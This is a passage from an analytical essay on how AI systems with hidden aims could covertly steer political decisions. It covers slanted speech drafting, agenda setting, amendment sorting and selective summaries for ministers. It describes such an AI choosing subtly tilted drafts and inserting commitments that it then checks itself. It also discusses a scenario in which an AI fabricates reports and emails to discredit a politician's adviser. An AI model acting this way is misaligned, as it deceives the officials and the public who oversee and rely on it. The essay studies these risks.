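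The AI changed how writers came across more when it had less to work from. Across 20 measures, the average shift was about 10 points when the AI started from a rating or a list of reasons, 6.0 points when the team asked it to improve a finished paragraph, and 4.8 points when they asked it to rewrite one. On this evidence, Burnham's aide took less of a risk than a member who gives the AI five bullet points. The AI also changed weak writing most. It raised perceived confidence by 18.3 points for writers whose own paragraphs made them seem unconfident, and by 2.6 points for those who already seemed confident. It would presumably change a professional speechwriter's draft less than a survey participant's.

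Röttger and colleagues then tried to reduce the effect. They showed some of a new group of 669 writers a pop-up warning before they edited and again before they chose a version. One warning was that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. That warning made no reliable difference to how often people edited the AI's text or how often they preferred it.

In a further study with 769 writers, the team told the AI to preserve the writer's position. The added extremity fell from 7.4 points to 6.2, a drop that could be due to chance. The team had more success using software to choose among several AI drafts. Using the readers' ratings, they trained one model to predict how extreme readers would find an AI draft, and another to predict, from a writer's list of reasons, how extreme readers would have found the writer's own paragraph. The software picked the draft whose predicted extremity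 was closest to the writer's, which reduced the added extremity to 3.4 points. But writers then preferred the AI's version 49% of the time instead of 59%, because the milder drafts had also lost some of the clarity and confidence they liked. The team concludes that developers have little incentive to offer such a tool.

Whoever controls the software could also reverse the method and have it pick, from several honest drafts, the one readers would find most favourable to the power station. The AI might have written any of these drafts anyway, so a politician who read the chosen one carefully would find nothing wrong. Someone would have to compare many drafts to see the tilt. Its effect on each audience would probably be small, judging by the modest gains Hackenburg's team got from picking the most persuasive of twelve replies.

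Two experiments from June 2026 measured how readers act on their impressions. In the first, 802 people received 20p and could send any part of it to the author of a paragraph. They understood that the author would get triple the amount sent and could return some of it. They sent 1.6p more to writers who had used AI. In the second, with 7,996 people, AI-assisted paragraphs moved opinions 1.4 points further than the same writers' own paragraphs.

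Both effects were larger where the AI had changed readers' impression of the writer most. Its advantage in persuasion was 2.9 points where it had changed that impression a lot, and undetectable where it had changed it little. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the distortion itself makes the writing more persuasive. Another possible explanation is that the AI changes weak writing most, so the heavily changed pairs probably included the worst human paragraphs, which would have been easy to improve on.

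The writers in these studies also had nothing at stake. A minister who expects hostile journalists to quote a speech has more reason to read the draft closely, and Röttger and colleagues accept that higher stakes might lead to more editing. It is unknown how much more closely politicians read, and Oliver's speech gives some reason to doubt that they read closely enough.

### When the drafter changes the writer's mind

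A biased assistant can also change what the writer believes, which matters more when the writer is a politician with a vote. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues published an experiment in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society. As they typed, an AI set to favour one side suggested how to continue. Their essays and their answers to a survey afterwards both shifted towards that side. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues later found the same shift on other issues in two experiments with more than 2,500 people. Most participants did not notice the bias, and warning them before or after they wrote did not prevent the shift.

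In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason. They gave 19 people the same task with a similarly biased assistant, then interviewed each person over a replay of the session that showed every suggestion and what the writer had done with it. They also analysed the logs of 1,291 writing sessions. People usually start writing by searching their memory for something to say. With the assistant running, writers spent much of their effort reading suggestions and deciding whether they agreed, often before they had finished working out their own ideas. They then built on the suggestions they had accepted. Topics the AI raised were more likely to appear in the essay, even after the researchers allowed for text accepted word for word. The writers felt in full control because they could always edit the result.

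Speed matters here because of timing, not because it lets the AI produce more arguments. The suggestions typically appeared after the writer had paused for about two seconds, while she was still thinking. If they had taken ten minutes, she would probably have had her own outline to judge them by. An even faster AI would add little, since it has to wait for the writer to pause.

Politicians tend to worry more about AI supplying their wording than their ideas. Ben Carr, a Liberal MP, told The Canadian Press that using AI to generate an entire speech would be "somewhat problematic" but that there was nothing wrong with using it to collect your thoughts. Allen also distinguishes between members using AI for research and merely reciting its output. That distinction makes sense for authenticity, but for steering, the early use is probably the greater concern. An AI consulted at the start can affect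 what the speaker decides to say, and perhaps what the speaker comes to think, while one that polishes a finished speech mainly changes how the speaker comes across.

It is uncertain how far these experiments apply to legislators. The researchers made the assistants biased on purpose, and they measured opinions soon after the writing, so the shifts may fade as the effects of conversation did. Many people have no firm view on whether social media is good for society, but a member of an energy committee may have argued about power stations for years. Party discipline also limits how much a change of mind can affect a vote. If an aide does the drafting, the assistant would shift the aide's opinion and affect the member only through the aide's advice.

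### Whether speeches move anyone

An AI would gain little by writing politicians' speeches if those speeches change little. The American political scientist George Edwards studied opinion polls around presidents' attempts to win support for their policies. In *On Deaf Ears* (2003), he found that presidents rarely moved the public towards their position. Those who failed included Ronald Reagan and Bill Clinton, two of the most admired speakers to hold the office. Reagan campaigned for years for aid to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua without persuading most of the public. Many people never hear a presidential speech, and most of those who do listen already have views.

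These presidents had excellent writers and larger audiences than almost anyone else, so a better draft probably would not have changed the outcome. A weakness of Edwards's method is that opponents were speaking too, so level polls may mean either that a speech did nothing or that it stopped support from falling.

Jeffrey Cohen studied presidents' State of the Union addresses, the annual speeches to Congress, in a 1995 article. He found that the more attention a president gave to the economy, foreign affairs or civil rights, the more people went on to name that subject as the country's most important problem. Mentioning the subject was enough, even without proposing anything. The effect had largely gone by the end of the year, except on foreign policy.

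Edwards's and Cohen's findings are compatible. A speech seems less likely to change what people think about a power station than to get them thinking about energy. A drafter with a hidden aim would therefore do better to choose the subject than to sharpen the arguments, and the choice of subject would also be easier to hide. Someone may check a false figure for household bills in a speech on the economy, but two extra paragraphs on energy security would look like ordinary padding.

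Both scholars studied presidents, whom the whole country can hear, but most of the speeches in the parliamentary counts had almost no audience. Smith describes Canadian members reading prepared texts into the record to fill time while nobody pays attention. Where parties vote as blocs, the result is usually settled before the debate begins. Most of the fifth of Canadian speech that Pangram flagged may therefore have made no difference to decisions, whoever wrote it.

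### Speeches that commit a government

Some speeches have effects without persuading anyone of an argument. In July 2012, when investors doubted that the euro would survive, Mario Draghi, head of the European Central Bank, said in London that the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve it. Investors responded to that commitment, and borrowing costs for Spain and Italy fell over the following months. The bank never had to buy any bonds under the programme it set up to honour the promise.

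A minister's words can also have legal effect. Since the 1992 ruling in *Pepper v Hart*, British courts have been able to consult what a minister told parliament about a bill if the resulting law is ambiguous. Suppose the minister defending the power station bill says that local councils will keep their right to object. Years later, that sentence might help a judge decide what an unclear clause means. An AI that had put the sentence in the minister's draft would then have influenced the law without changing anyone's opinion of the station.

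Commitments therefore offer a covert drafter more effect per word than claims or frames do. They are also harder to hide, because people who rely on a commitment want to know that it is real. A finance ministry that hears an unexpected spending promise will ask who agreed to it, and British ministers are supposed to clear major speeches with Downing Street. The changes most likely to survive are small ones that only a specialist would recognise as important, such as replacing "intends to" with "will", or defining a term slightly more broadly than the bill does.

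Clearance catches commitments added by the drafter only if the check is independent of the drafter. An official with forty pages to clear in a morning may ask an AI whether they contain any new commitments. If the same model drafted the speech, the system that added a commitment will also be the one checking for it.

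## Choosing what is decided and in what order

An official who draws up a committee's list of options, or the order in which it votes on them, can change the result without changing what any member wants. A speech, by contrast, has to change somebody's opinion or at least commit the speaker to a position.

### Three members and three power stations

Suppose that a committee of three has to choose between gas, wind and nuclear power for a new station.

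| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | Gas | Wind | Nuclear |
| Brown | Nuclear | Gas | Wind |
| Costa | Wind | Nuclear | Gas |

Ahmed and Brown prefer gas to wind. Ahmed and Costa prefer wind to nuclear. Brown and Costa prefer nuclear to gas. Each member's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a circle, which political scientists call a voting cycle. Every option loses to one of the others, so the outcome depends on the voting procedure. A common one is to vote on two options and then put the winner against the third.

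| First vote | Final vote | Result if members vote for what they prefer | Result if members look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas or wind | Winner against nuclear | Nuclear | Wind |
| Wind or nuclear | Winner against gas | Gas | Nuclear |
| Nuclear or gas | Winner against wind | Wind | Gas |

If members vote for what they prefer, the option put last always wins, so a chair who wants wind should put wind last. The final column shows what happens if the members know one another's rankings and think a step ahead. In the first row, Ahmed can see that if gas wins the first vote, it will then lose to nuclear, his last choice. He therefore votes for wind at the start, and wind wins. The chair can still get any of the three results, but only by guessing correctly how the members will vote, because putting wind last leads to gas if the committee looks ahead.

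Political options usually differ in several ways at once, and in 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that cycles are then almost unavoidable. They are rarer under other assumptions. If each of three members is equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings of three options, a cycle turns up in 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 6%. If the options differ only along one scale, such as cost, and each member prefers options closer to their own ideal, a cycle among three members cannot happen.

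### McKelvey's theorem

Each option can be drawn as a point on a map, with the size of the power station along one axis and its subsidy along the other. Each member has an ideal point and prefers whichever option is nearer to it. By McKelvey's theorem, a chain of majority votes leads from any option to any other unless there is an option that no other can beat in a majority vote. Such an option requires a very unlikely balance among the members. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to a much wider range of preferences and pointed out that the chain can end at an option that is worse for everybody than another one available.

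It seems to follow that anyone with sole control of the agenda can get whatever they want. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, list what that conclusion takes for granted:

- The agenda-setter knows every member's preferences.
- Members always vote for the option they prefer, even if they barely prefer it, and do not look ahead or make deals.
- The agenda-setter can put up as many proposals as necessary, in any order and as different from one another as they like.

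Even if all of this holds, Feld and colleagues show that moving a decision far from the centre of opinion is slow. The limit depends on the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half of the members' ideal points on either side. The yolk is small when the members are spread fairly evenly around a common centre. Their geometry implies that one vote can move the outcome away from the centre by at most twice the yolk's radius. With a radius of 2 units, getting from the centre to a point 40 units out would take at least ten votes, and the proposals might have to swing wildly from one side of the map to the other. A committee would question such a sequence. An agenda-setter can therefore steer covertly most easily when the members disagree in several ways at once and the hidden aim is fairly moderate.

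Legislatures also have rules that stop the cycling. *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (Shepsle, 1979) examines voting on one feature at a time. If members settle the size of the station and then its subsidy, each question has a middle position that no majority wants to leave. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed in 1984 that announcing the whole agenda in advance also helps, provided that members look ahead. The agenda-setter then cannot get any option that the status quo "covers", meaning that the status quo beats both that option and everything that option could beat.

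These results counter the most alarming reading of McKelvey, but someone still has to decide how to divide the bill into questions, and that choice can also determine the outcome.

### The flying club

*Agenda Influence and Its Implications* (1977) describes how Michael Levine, a law professor, and Charles Plott, an economist, used an agenda to steer a vote in their flying club. The club was going to choose a new fleet of aircraft at one meeting, by majority vote. Earlier discussions had narrowed the options to a few hundred possible fleets, about which members had strong and conflicting opinions. Levine and Plott had preferences of their own. Using what they had learned about the members' wishes, they split the choice into a series of questions about the kinds and numbers of aircraft, so that members never compared whole fleets side by side. The club chose the fleet Levine and Plott wanted.

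The members knew the agenda, since they had to follow it to vote, but they did not have Levine and Plott's forecast of where it would lead.

A smaller club shows how such an agenda works. Two of its five members want fast planes, two want large planes, and one wants to repair the old ones. Repair is the second choice of the other four. If the chair first asks whether to buy new planes or repair the old ones, and members vote for the side that includes their favourite, new planes win by four to one. The fifth member then decides between fast and large. Yet repair would have beaten either kind of new plane by three to two in a direct vote, so the majority preferences contain no cycle. A reasonable opening question was enough to eliminate the compromise that a majority preferred.

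A show of hands beforehand could have saved the compromise. If the members who wanted large planes had known that fast planes were going to win, they would have done better to vote for repair at the start. This kind of agenda-setter depends on knowing more about the members than they know about one another.

One meeting cannot show what the real club would have chosen under a different agenda, so Plott and Levine then ran laboratory committees. They varied the agenda and controlled what each participant wanted by paying them according to which option won. Their model allowed for people who judged a group of options by the best one in it, by the worst, or by the average. They concluded in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) that controlling the agenda can be enough on its own to control a group's decision "within a range of circumstances", but said that nobody yet knew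 how wide the range was. Unlike the participants, real legislators also have staff, parties and years of experience with one another.

### Take it or leave it

Parliaments in the British and American tradition normally put the status quo into the last vote, so the final proposal has to beat it, whatever the agenda-setter does before then. Feld and colleagues point out that the agenda-setter can therefore do no better than to pick the proposal they like most among those that would win that vote, and offer it alone.

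Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how much someone gains by controlling which proposal goes to a vote. Their agenda-setter is an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest possible budget and has the sole right to propose one. If voters reject it, spending goes to a fallback level fixed by law.

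A voter whose ideal budget is 40, and who dislikes spending too much and too little equally, will accept any budget at least as close to 40 as the fallback is. If the fallback is 10, which is 30 below the ideal, the voter will accept up to 70, which is 30 above it. If the fallback is 35, the voter will accept no more than 45. In general, the highest acceptable budget is twice the ideal minus the fallback. If this voter's support decides the result, the official proposes 70 in the first case and 45 in the second, although the voter's ideal is 40 in both. If the fallback is 40 or more, the official cannot get any increase.

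An agenda-setter can take more when the fallback is worse. Romer and Rosenthal concluded, surprisingly, that voters may be better off if an official can spend some money without asking them. If every penny needs approval, the fallback is zero, and our voter would accept a budget of 80 rather than have no schools. Romer and Rosenthal proposed Oregon as a test because each school district's fallback there depended on its 1916 spending, increased by 6% a year, and so varied widely for reasons no current superintendent could control. Their later studies of Oregon's school votes broadly supported the model.

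A covert agenda-setter has good reason to target the fallback, which is what happens if a proposal is rejected. An adviser who gets the vote on a new power station delayed until the old one is about to close makes rejection worse for members, who will then accept a station they would have refused a year earlier. Selective briefing could have the same effect by making the fallback look worse than it is.

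The official loses all of this power if anyone else can make a proposal. A member who offers 40 against the official's 70 will win the voter's support, and an official who expects that will start much closer to 40. But the right to propose is of little use to a member who first sees a 200-page text twenty minutes before the deadline. An official with a fast AI could keep rewriting the text until the last moment. If the member also has a fast AI and the rules still allow amendments, it could write the member's amendment in those twenty minutes.

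### Getting the country to talk about energy

An agenda-setter can also act earlier, by influencing which issues the public thinks the government should deal with. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw studied this during the 1968 US presidential election. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what the main issues were, and counted how much attention the news media there gave to each issue. The voters' ranking of the issues was almost identical to the media's, with a correlation of 0.97. That figure was unusually high, but McCombs reports in a later review that most such comparisons have found correlations of 0.5 or more.

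A correlation does not show whether editors led their readers or followed them. Editors cover what their readers already care about, and a war or a blackout gets the attention of both. To separate these explanations, researchers had to randomize when news stories appeared.

In 2017, Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White published an experiment that had taken nearly five years of negotiation with American news outlets to arrange. They chose a broad policy area, such as immigration or energy, and two to five outlets, mostly small, agreed on a subject within that area and wrote stories about it. The researchers then picked two similar weeks and randomly chose one for the stories to run in. They did this 35 times between October 2014 and March 2016, and compared what Americans posted on Twitter in each pair of weeks.

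On the day after publication, posts about the policy area rose by 19.4%, or about 4,400. Over the week, the stories produced about 13,200 extra posts, which is 62.7% of an average day's volume, or a 10.4% increase for the week. The effect had disappeared by about the sixth day. It was similar for Democrats and Republicans, and for people with many followers and few. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points in the direction of the articles, though this could be because people on one side posted more, not because anyone changed their mind.

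About three outlets, most of them far smaller than *The New York Times*, were enough to do this. As far as the researchers could tell, no reader complained of anything unusual, which shows that outlets can coordinate the timing of stories without attracting attention. The journalists knew about the experiment and wrote what they wanted, so this was not deception by a hidden author. An AI that suggested story ideas to many newsrooms could coordinate timing in a similar way without any agreement between editors.

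The experiment did not measure whether the articles led a legislature to take up a subject, let alone whether they changed a political decision. To get well-matched pairs of weeks, the researchers mostly had to choose quiet ones, so the effect might be different in a week of big news. The articles generated about a hundredth as many extra posts as one new episode of the television drama *Scandal*.

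News may also affect what people talk about much more than what they think. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments run with Focus Online, a large German news site, on about 15,000 people in total. Participants saw true or false stories on crime, the economy, the environment or gender equality. The stories had large effects on their factual beliefs but almost no effect on their political attitudes or policy preferences, at least in the short term. This fits Jeffrey Cohen's finding about presidential speeches. An AI working to get a power station built could try to keep energy in the news during the month when the government was planning its legislation, using real stories as well as fake public demand.

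### AI among the amendments

Parliaments already use AI for some of the clerical work behind their agendas. The Italian Senate has experimented with software that groups similarly worded amendments, according to *How AI helps Italian Senate manage amendments*, published by the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments. Opposition members sometimes file huge numbers of amendments that differ by a few words to delay a bill, and staff have to organise them all and schedule the votes. Tech Policy Press' *Governments are using AI to draft legislation* reports that Italy's lower house has backed a project that summarises committee amendments, and that Brazil's Chamber of Deputies uses a system called Ulysses to classify legislative material.

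The way amendments are grouped can decide whether one of them gets a vote. Under an Italian practice nicknamed the "kangaroo", the rejection of one amendment lets the chair skip others with the same content. If software groups a serious amendment on power station subsidies with forty time-wasting ones, and nobody notices, it may be dropped with them without a vote. Another entry in the IPU collection describes a system that lets users change the number of groups or define the groups themselves. With fewer groups, more amendments that differ in substance will end up together. A further entry, on using similarity scores to deal with inadmissible amendments, warns of false positives and recommends human checks, though the IPU also lists more consistent treatment of similar amendments as a benefit.

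The closest match to the theory is an algorithm that puts amendments in order for presentation and voting. Staff can reorder them by hand, and the IPU suggests measuring success partly by the percentage they move. A low percentage could mean that the algorithm is right or that nobody is checking closely. Parliamentary rules normally fix much of the order, so an algorithm that only applies those rules leaves little room for manipulation, and clerks can check its output against the rulebook. The risk grows if a more general AI decides the cases where the rules leave a choice.

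In May 2026, the office in Britain's House of Commons that handles members' written questions to ministers got an AI feature that lists earlier questions at least 80% similar to a new one (Parallel Parliament, *Written Questions*, 2026). House rules restrict questions that ministers have already answered, but a question can be 80% similar to an old one and still differ in a word that changes its meaning. When the Conservative MP Kevin Hollinrake asked how accurate the feature was, he was told that the office found it helpful, that staff made the decisions, and that members could have a demonstration (UK Parliament, *Written Questions*, 2026). The reply did not include an error rate.

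The volume of text is likely to push parliaments further in this direction. If members can write ten times as many amendments, staff may be able to handle them only with more AI. The European Parliament is preparing new recommendations on AI in response to a rise in AI-assisted amendments (Le Monde Informatique, *Le Parlement européen met en garde contre les dérives de l'IA*). Its president, Roberta Metsola, accepts that AI can help members draft amendments but insists that members remain personally responsible for their decisions (Kitson, 2026, *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*).

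None of these cases involves a hidden aim, and in most of them a person reviews the result. They also concern sorting, which leaves much more evidence to check than drafting a list of options does. If an official asks a chatbot for four ways to replace an old power station and sends the minister three of them, the minister cannot tell that there was a fourth, and neither of them can tell that the chatbot left out a fifth.

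### Knowing what every member wants

An agenda-setter's greatest practical obstacle is not knowing what the members want. Romer and Rosenthal assumed that their official knew the voters' preferences, and their formula shows how much that knowledge is worth. Suppose the fallback is 10 and the official knows only that the decisive voter's ideal is between 35 and 45. A proposal of 70 will fail if the ideal is 35, leaving the official with 10, so the largest safe proposal is 60. If the official learns that the ideal is exactly 40, they can safely propose 70 and gain another 10.

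A fast AI could gain an advantage here by speeding up the slowest part of the work, which is reading what members have said to learn their preferences. If everyone's preferences are known, an ordinary computer can quickly test all of the roughly 1.8 million orders in which members could vote on ten options one after another. But if each of the 650 members of the House of Commons had put 20,000 words on the record about energy, a person reading at 240 words a minute would need about 900 hours, or more than five months of office time, to read them all. An AI could reread everything whenever somebody tabled a new amendment.

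The British government already has a tool for searching parliamentary records. *Parlex*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes a system that finds relevant material in these records, summarises it with a language model and adds details about the parliamentarians and their roles. The system is meant to make parliamentary information easier to find, and users have to interpret the results themselves. But a record of what parliamentarians have said about power stations is also a reasonable starting point for predicting which one each of them would accept.

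The public record is only a starting point. Members say things in public because their party expects it, and many have never spoken about the detail that will decide the vote. Party whips, whose job is to get members to vote with their party, learn members' positions by asking them in private. Where parties vote as blocs, a few conversations between leaders may be more useful than 13 million words of speeches. The AI's advantage should be greatest in large bodies with weak party discipline and long public records, and smaller in a cabinet, where members mostly disagree in private.

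Parliamentary speeches are public, so an opposition party with a similar AI could also estimate the members' preferences. If the chair announced the order of votes a day in advance, the party could test whether a different order would produce a different winner, and tell its members the result before they voted.

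## Choosing what decision-makers know

A minister who sets her own agenda can still depend on others for the facts. A 400-page report on a proposed power station contains about 120,000 words and would take her more than eight hours to read, while a one-page summary takes two minutes. An AI can read the report and write the summary almost immediately, which makes it a natural choice for the job. Whoever writes the summary has to leave out more than 99% of the text.

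### A lenient test that doubles the approvals

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that a biased adviser can sway a minister even when she knows about the bias and reasons correctly. The paper's example is a prosecutor persuading a judge, but it applies equally to a minister's decisions about power stations.

Suppose that 30% of proposed projects are sound. The minister can't tell which ones, and she approves a project if she thinks the chance that it is sound is at least 50%. Her adviser wants every project approved. If the adviser tells her nothing, she rejects them all. If the adviser arranges a perfect test, she approves the 30% that are sound. But the adviser can do better with a lenient test, which every sound project passes and which three in seven unsound projects also pass. Out of 100 projects, the results are:

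| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Unsound | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Half of the projects that pass are sound, which is just enough for the minister to approve them, so she approves all 60. She knows how the test works, why the adviser chose it, and that only 30 of the 100 projects are sound, but she still can't do better by ignoring the results.

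More generally, if a share *p* of projects is sound and the minister needs a probability of at least *t* that a project is sound, where *t* is larger than *p*, the adviser can get at most *p*/*t* of all projects approved. This is because sound projects are only a share *p* of the total but must make up at least a share *t* of those approved. A stricter minister who required 75% would approve only 40 projects, 30 of them sound.

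The advice is worth nothing to the original minister. Without it, she would reject everything and be right about the 70 unsound projects. With it, she is right about the 30 sound projects she approves and the 40 unsound ones she rejects, again 70 in total. A perfect test would have made her right about every project.

An adviser can influence a decision-maker even if every report she receives is true, by choosing what to investigate. Kamenica and Gentzkow apply this idea to lobbying groups that choose which studies to fund. An AI adviser could do something similar by choosing which cost model to run or which experts' work to look for.

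### If the minister does not know the rule

The example assumes that the adviser and the minister agree on the 30%, that the adviser chooses a test in advance and reports the result whatever it is, and that the minister knows how the test works. Real advice often fails to meet these conditions, which sometimes hurts the adviser.

*Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a prosecutor who doesn't know how likely guilt is before the investigation, though the judge does. An adviser in the same position might design the test for a starting probability of 30% when the minister knows that it is 20%. A pass would then raise her estimate only to 37%, and she would approve nothing. As with setting an agenda, the adviser needs to know what the decision-maker already believes.

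Advisers also break their own rules, for example by running five analyses and mentioning only the one they like. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* analyses a sender whose official reports follow the announced rule only some of the time and otherwise say whatever the sender wants. In the minister's case, if she believes that the adviser follows the rule at least four times in seven, the adviser can still get 60 approvals by making the official test stricter to make up for the cheating. Below that threshold, a favourable report is such weak evidence that she approves nothing. A suspicious minister is therefore partly protected, because her adviser cannot credibly promise to follow the rule.

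An AI may be better than a person at making that promise. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) treats the release of a model as a commitment, because a released version has fixed weights, the numbers that determine its answers. But the minister can't work out the rule from billions of weights, so she has to learn it from experience or from someone who has tested the model for bias.

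If the rule is secret, the limit of 60 no longer holds. A minister who wrongly believes that the test is perfect will approve all 100 projects if all 100 pass. The 70 that turn out badly would eventually expose the adviser. Exposure might take a year with monthly forecasts, but it could take decades with power stations. A more careful adviser could pass the 30 sound projects and only five unsound ones, and the failures would look like bad luck.

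### Four sources and one AI

A scenario published online in early 2026 describes a cruder way of controlling what a politician knows. Its author argues that powerful AIs with hidden aims could be extremely persuasive, and imagines one that wants a politician to distrust a longtime adviser. The AI tells the politician that the adviser is secretly undermining him. The chief of staff mentions that the adviser has been away a lot and leaving work to his AI. A think tank publishes graphs showing that the adviser's foreign policy ideas have turned out badly. Constituents send emails demanding action on an issue the adviser had said to ignore. When the politician asks for the other side, the AI gives him the weakest arguments for it.

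An AI fabricated the think tank's report and some of the emails, and the rest of the evidence also traces back to it, directly or indirectly. The politician has good reason to trust the AI, because the last time he ignored its advice, on an infrastructure bill, his state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs.

The politician's mistake is to count the same evidence several times. Suppose he starts with a 5% suspicion that the adviser is disloyal, and each piece of evidence is three times as likely if the suspicion is true as if it is false. Four independent pieces would raise his suspicion to 81%. If all four repeat one AI's claim, they count as one piece and should raise it only to 14%. That is still far too high if the AI is lying, but few people would dismiss a colleague of many years over a 14% suspicion.

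A reader replied that human experts are often biased too, because they exaggerate the threats from their own field or have political agendas. The reader added that politicians trust experts too much or too little, but that these problems have not destroyed democracies. The reader expected AI advisers to cause similar problems, unless the world became so confusing that politicians had to defer to AI on almost everything.

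The author answered that biased human advisers had been tolerable because each found it hard to influence many other decision-makers, and because the politician still did most of the important thinking, such as asking what the adviser stood to gain and talking to people who disagreed. An AI that summarises documents and conversations for the politician and for colleagues would weaken both protections. The two then came close to agreeing. The reader accepted that much more capable AIs would create a strong temptation to defer, but thought "persuasion" was the wrong word for it. The author said that the AI might not need to be very good at persuasion.

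This seems right, and it makes the experiments on persuasion less decisive than they look, because a politician who has stopped checking doesn't need to be persuaded. But the scenario relies on generous assumptions. Its AI outperforms people at every job that can be done remotely, and nobody has put safeguards in place. The AI also has to keep its story consistent across several sources for a month while the accused adviser, who has good reason to investigate, is still in the building.

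### Budgets made with a biased adviser

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested the simpler case of a person making a decision with one biased AI. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, they asked 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, to act as a city's mayor and divide money among four services. Each participant drafted a budget, sent it to an AI for feedback, discussed it and submitted a final version. Hidden instructions made the AI liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants given a biased AI moved their budgets towards its side, even when that side was not their own. The table gives the average change from first draft to final budget, in percentage points, for participants whose AI leaned towards the opposing side.

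| Participants | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with a conservative AI | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with a liberal AI | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

All but the last figure are clearly different from zero. A typical conversation had only about five exchanges. The biased AIs used persuasive techniques similar to the neutral one's, but they stressed different things, such as the safety of citizens or a fairer society, which is close to what a slanted summary does.

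The participants also gave their opinions on obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. In that task, most used the AI like a search engine and only about 6% asked for its opinion, compared with 48% in the budget task. People seem more willing to ask for a recommendation when they have to make a decision, as ministers usually do.

About 54% of the people with a biased AI noticed the bias, and it moved them about as much as it moved the others. This comparison was not randomised and the groups were small, so it is weak evidence that noticing doesn't help. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a larger experiment, randomised whether people received a warning. Its 2,144 American participants discussed economic policy with ChatGPT, which persuaded them less if they had first read that its training data favoured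 the other party. People may be more likely to argue back when they are warned in advance of an opponent's bias than when they notice a slant halfway through a helpful conversation. A warning about party bias would not help against an AI whose hidden aim was to get one particular power station built.

Fisher and colleagues used GPT-3.5, now a very old model, and measured the effect immediately. Their volunteers were not officials, and a real mayor would have a finance department to consult. But newer work has found similar effects. In Akbulut and colleagues' public policy experiments, people who talked to an AI with a hidden goal were more likely to sign a petition supporting its side than people who read one-sided information cards, though they were not more likely to give money. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports a trial with 233 people in which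 an AI with hidden aims moved their preferences towards harmful options. Giving the AI a set of proven manipulation strategies did not increase the effect.

Even a short AI summary can influence readers without any conversation. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results, some with an AI summary that stressed either the benefits or the harms of a topic. Attitudes and policy support among those who saw a summary moved towards its position. Current products do not seem to use this effect to steer readers. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examined 41,331 news summaries from three browsers and found them mostly accurate and less slanted than the articles. But an audit of news summaries would not catch a model that slanted only its summaries of energy reports.

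### Who already asks

Governments have adopted AI largely for reading, sorting and summarising. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) attributes this to legislators having more proposals than they have time to consider. In June 2025 the British government published the results of a trial in which 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot for three months, saving them an estimated 26 minutes a day. In May 2025 it had announced that an AI tool called Consult had sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The tool found nearly the same themes as the officials who checked it. If officials stop checking, ministers will depend on Consult for their knowledge of what the public said.

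Some politicians ask AI for advice directly. Records released in 2025 showed that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. That August the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often used AI for a second opinion. In July 2025, Grok 4 was looking up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some questions. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's networks.

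These examples show access but not steering, and most of the questions were harmless. A British case shows how AI output can enter a decision without anyone intending it. In autumn 2025, the authorities in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a football match, relying partly on a police report that cited a match between the club and West Ham that never took place. The chief constable first told MPs that no AI had been involved, then wrote to them in January 2026 that the error had come from Copilot. People caught the error because anyone can look up a football fixture. It would have been much harder to notice that a summary had left out a real match.

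### Handing decisions over

In November 2026, AI companies argued publicly about how much authority people should give to machines. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, believed humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Mills also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February of life-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said that people should stay in charge of many decisions even if they made them less well.

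Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a handover of society to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei replied on the day of the Axios report that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026). Axios stood by its story. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

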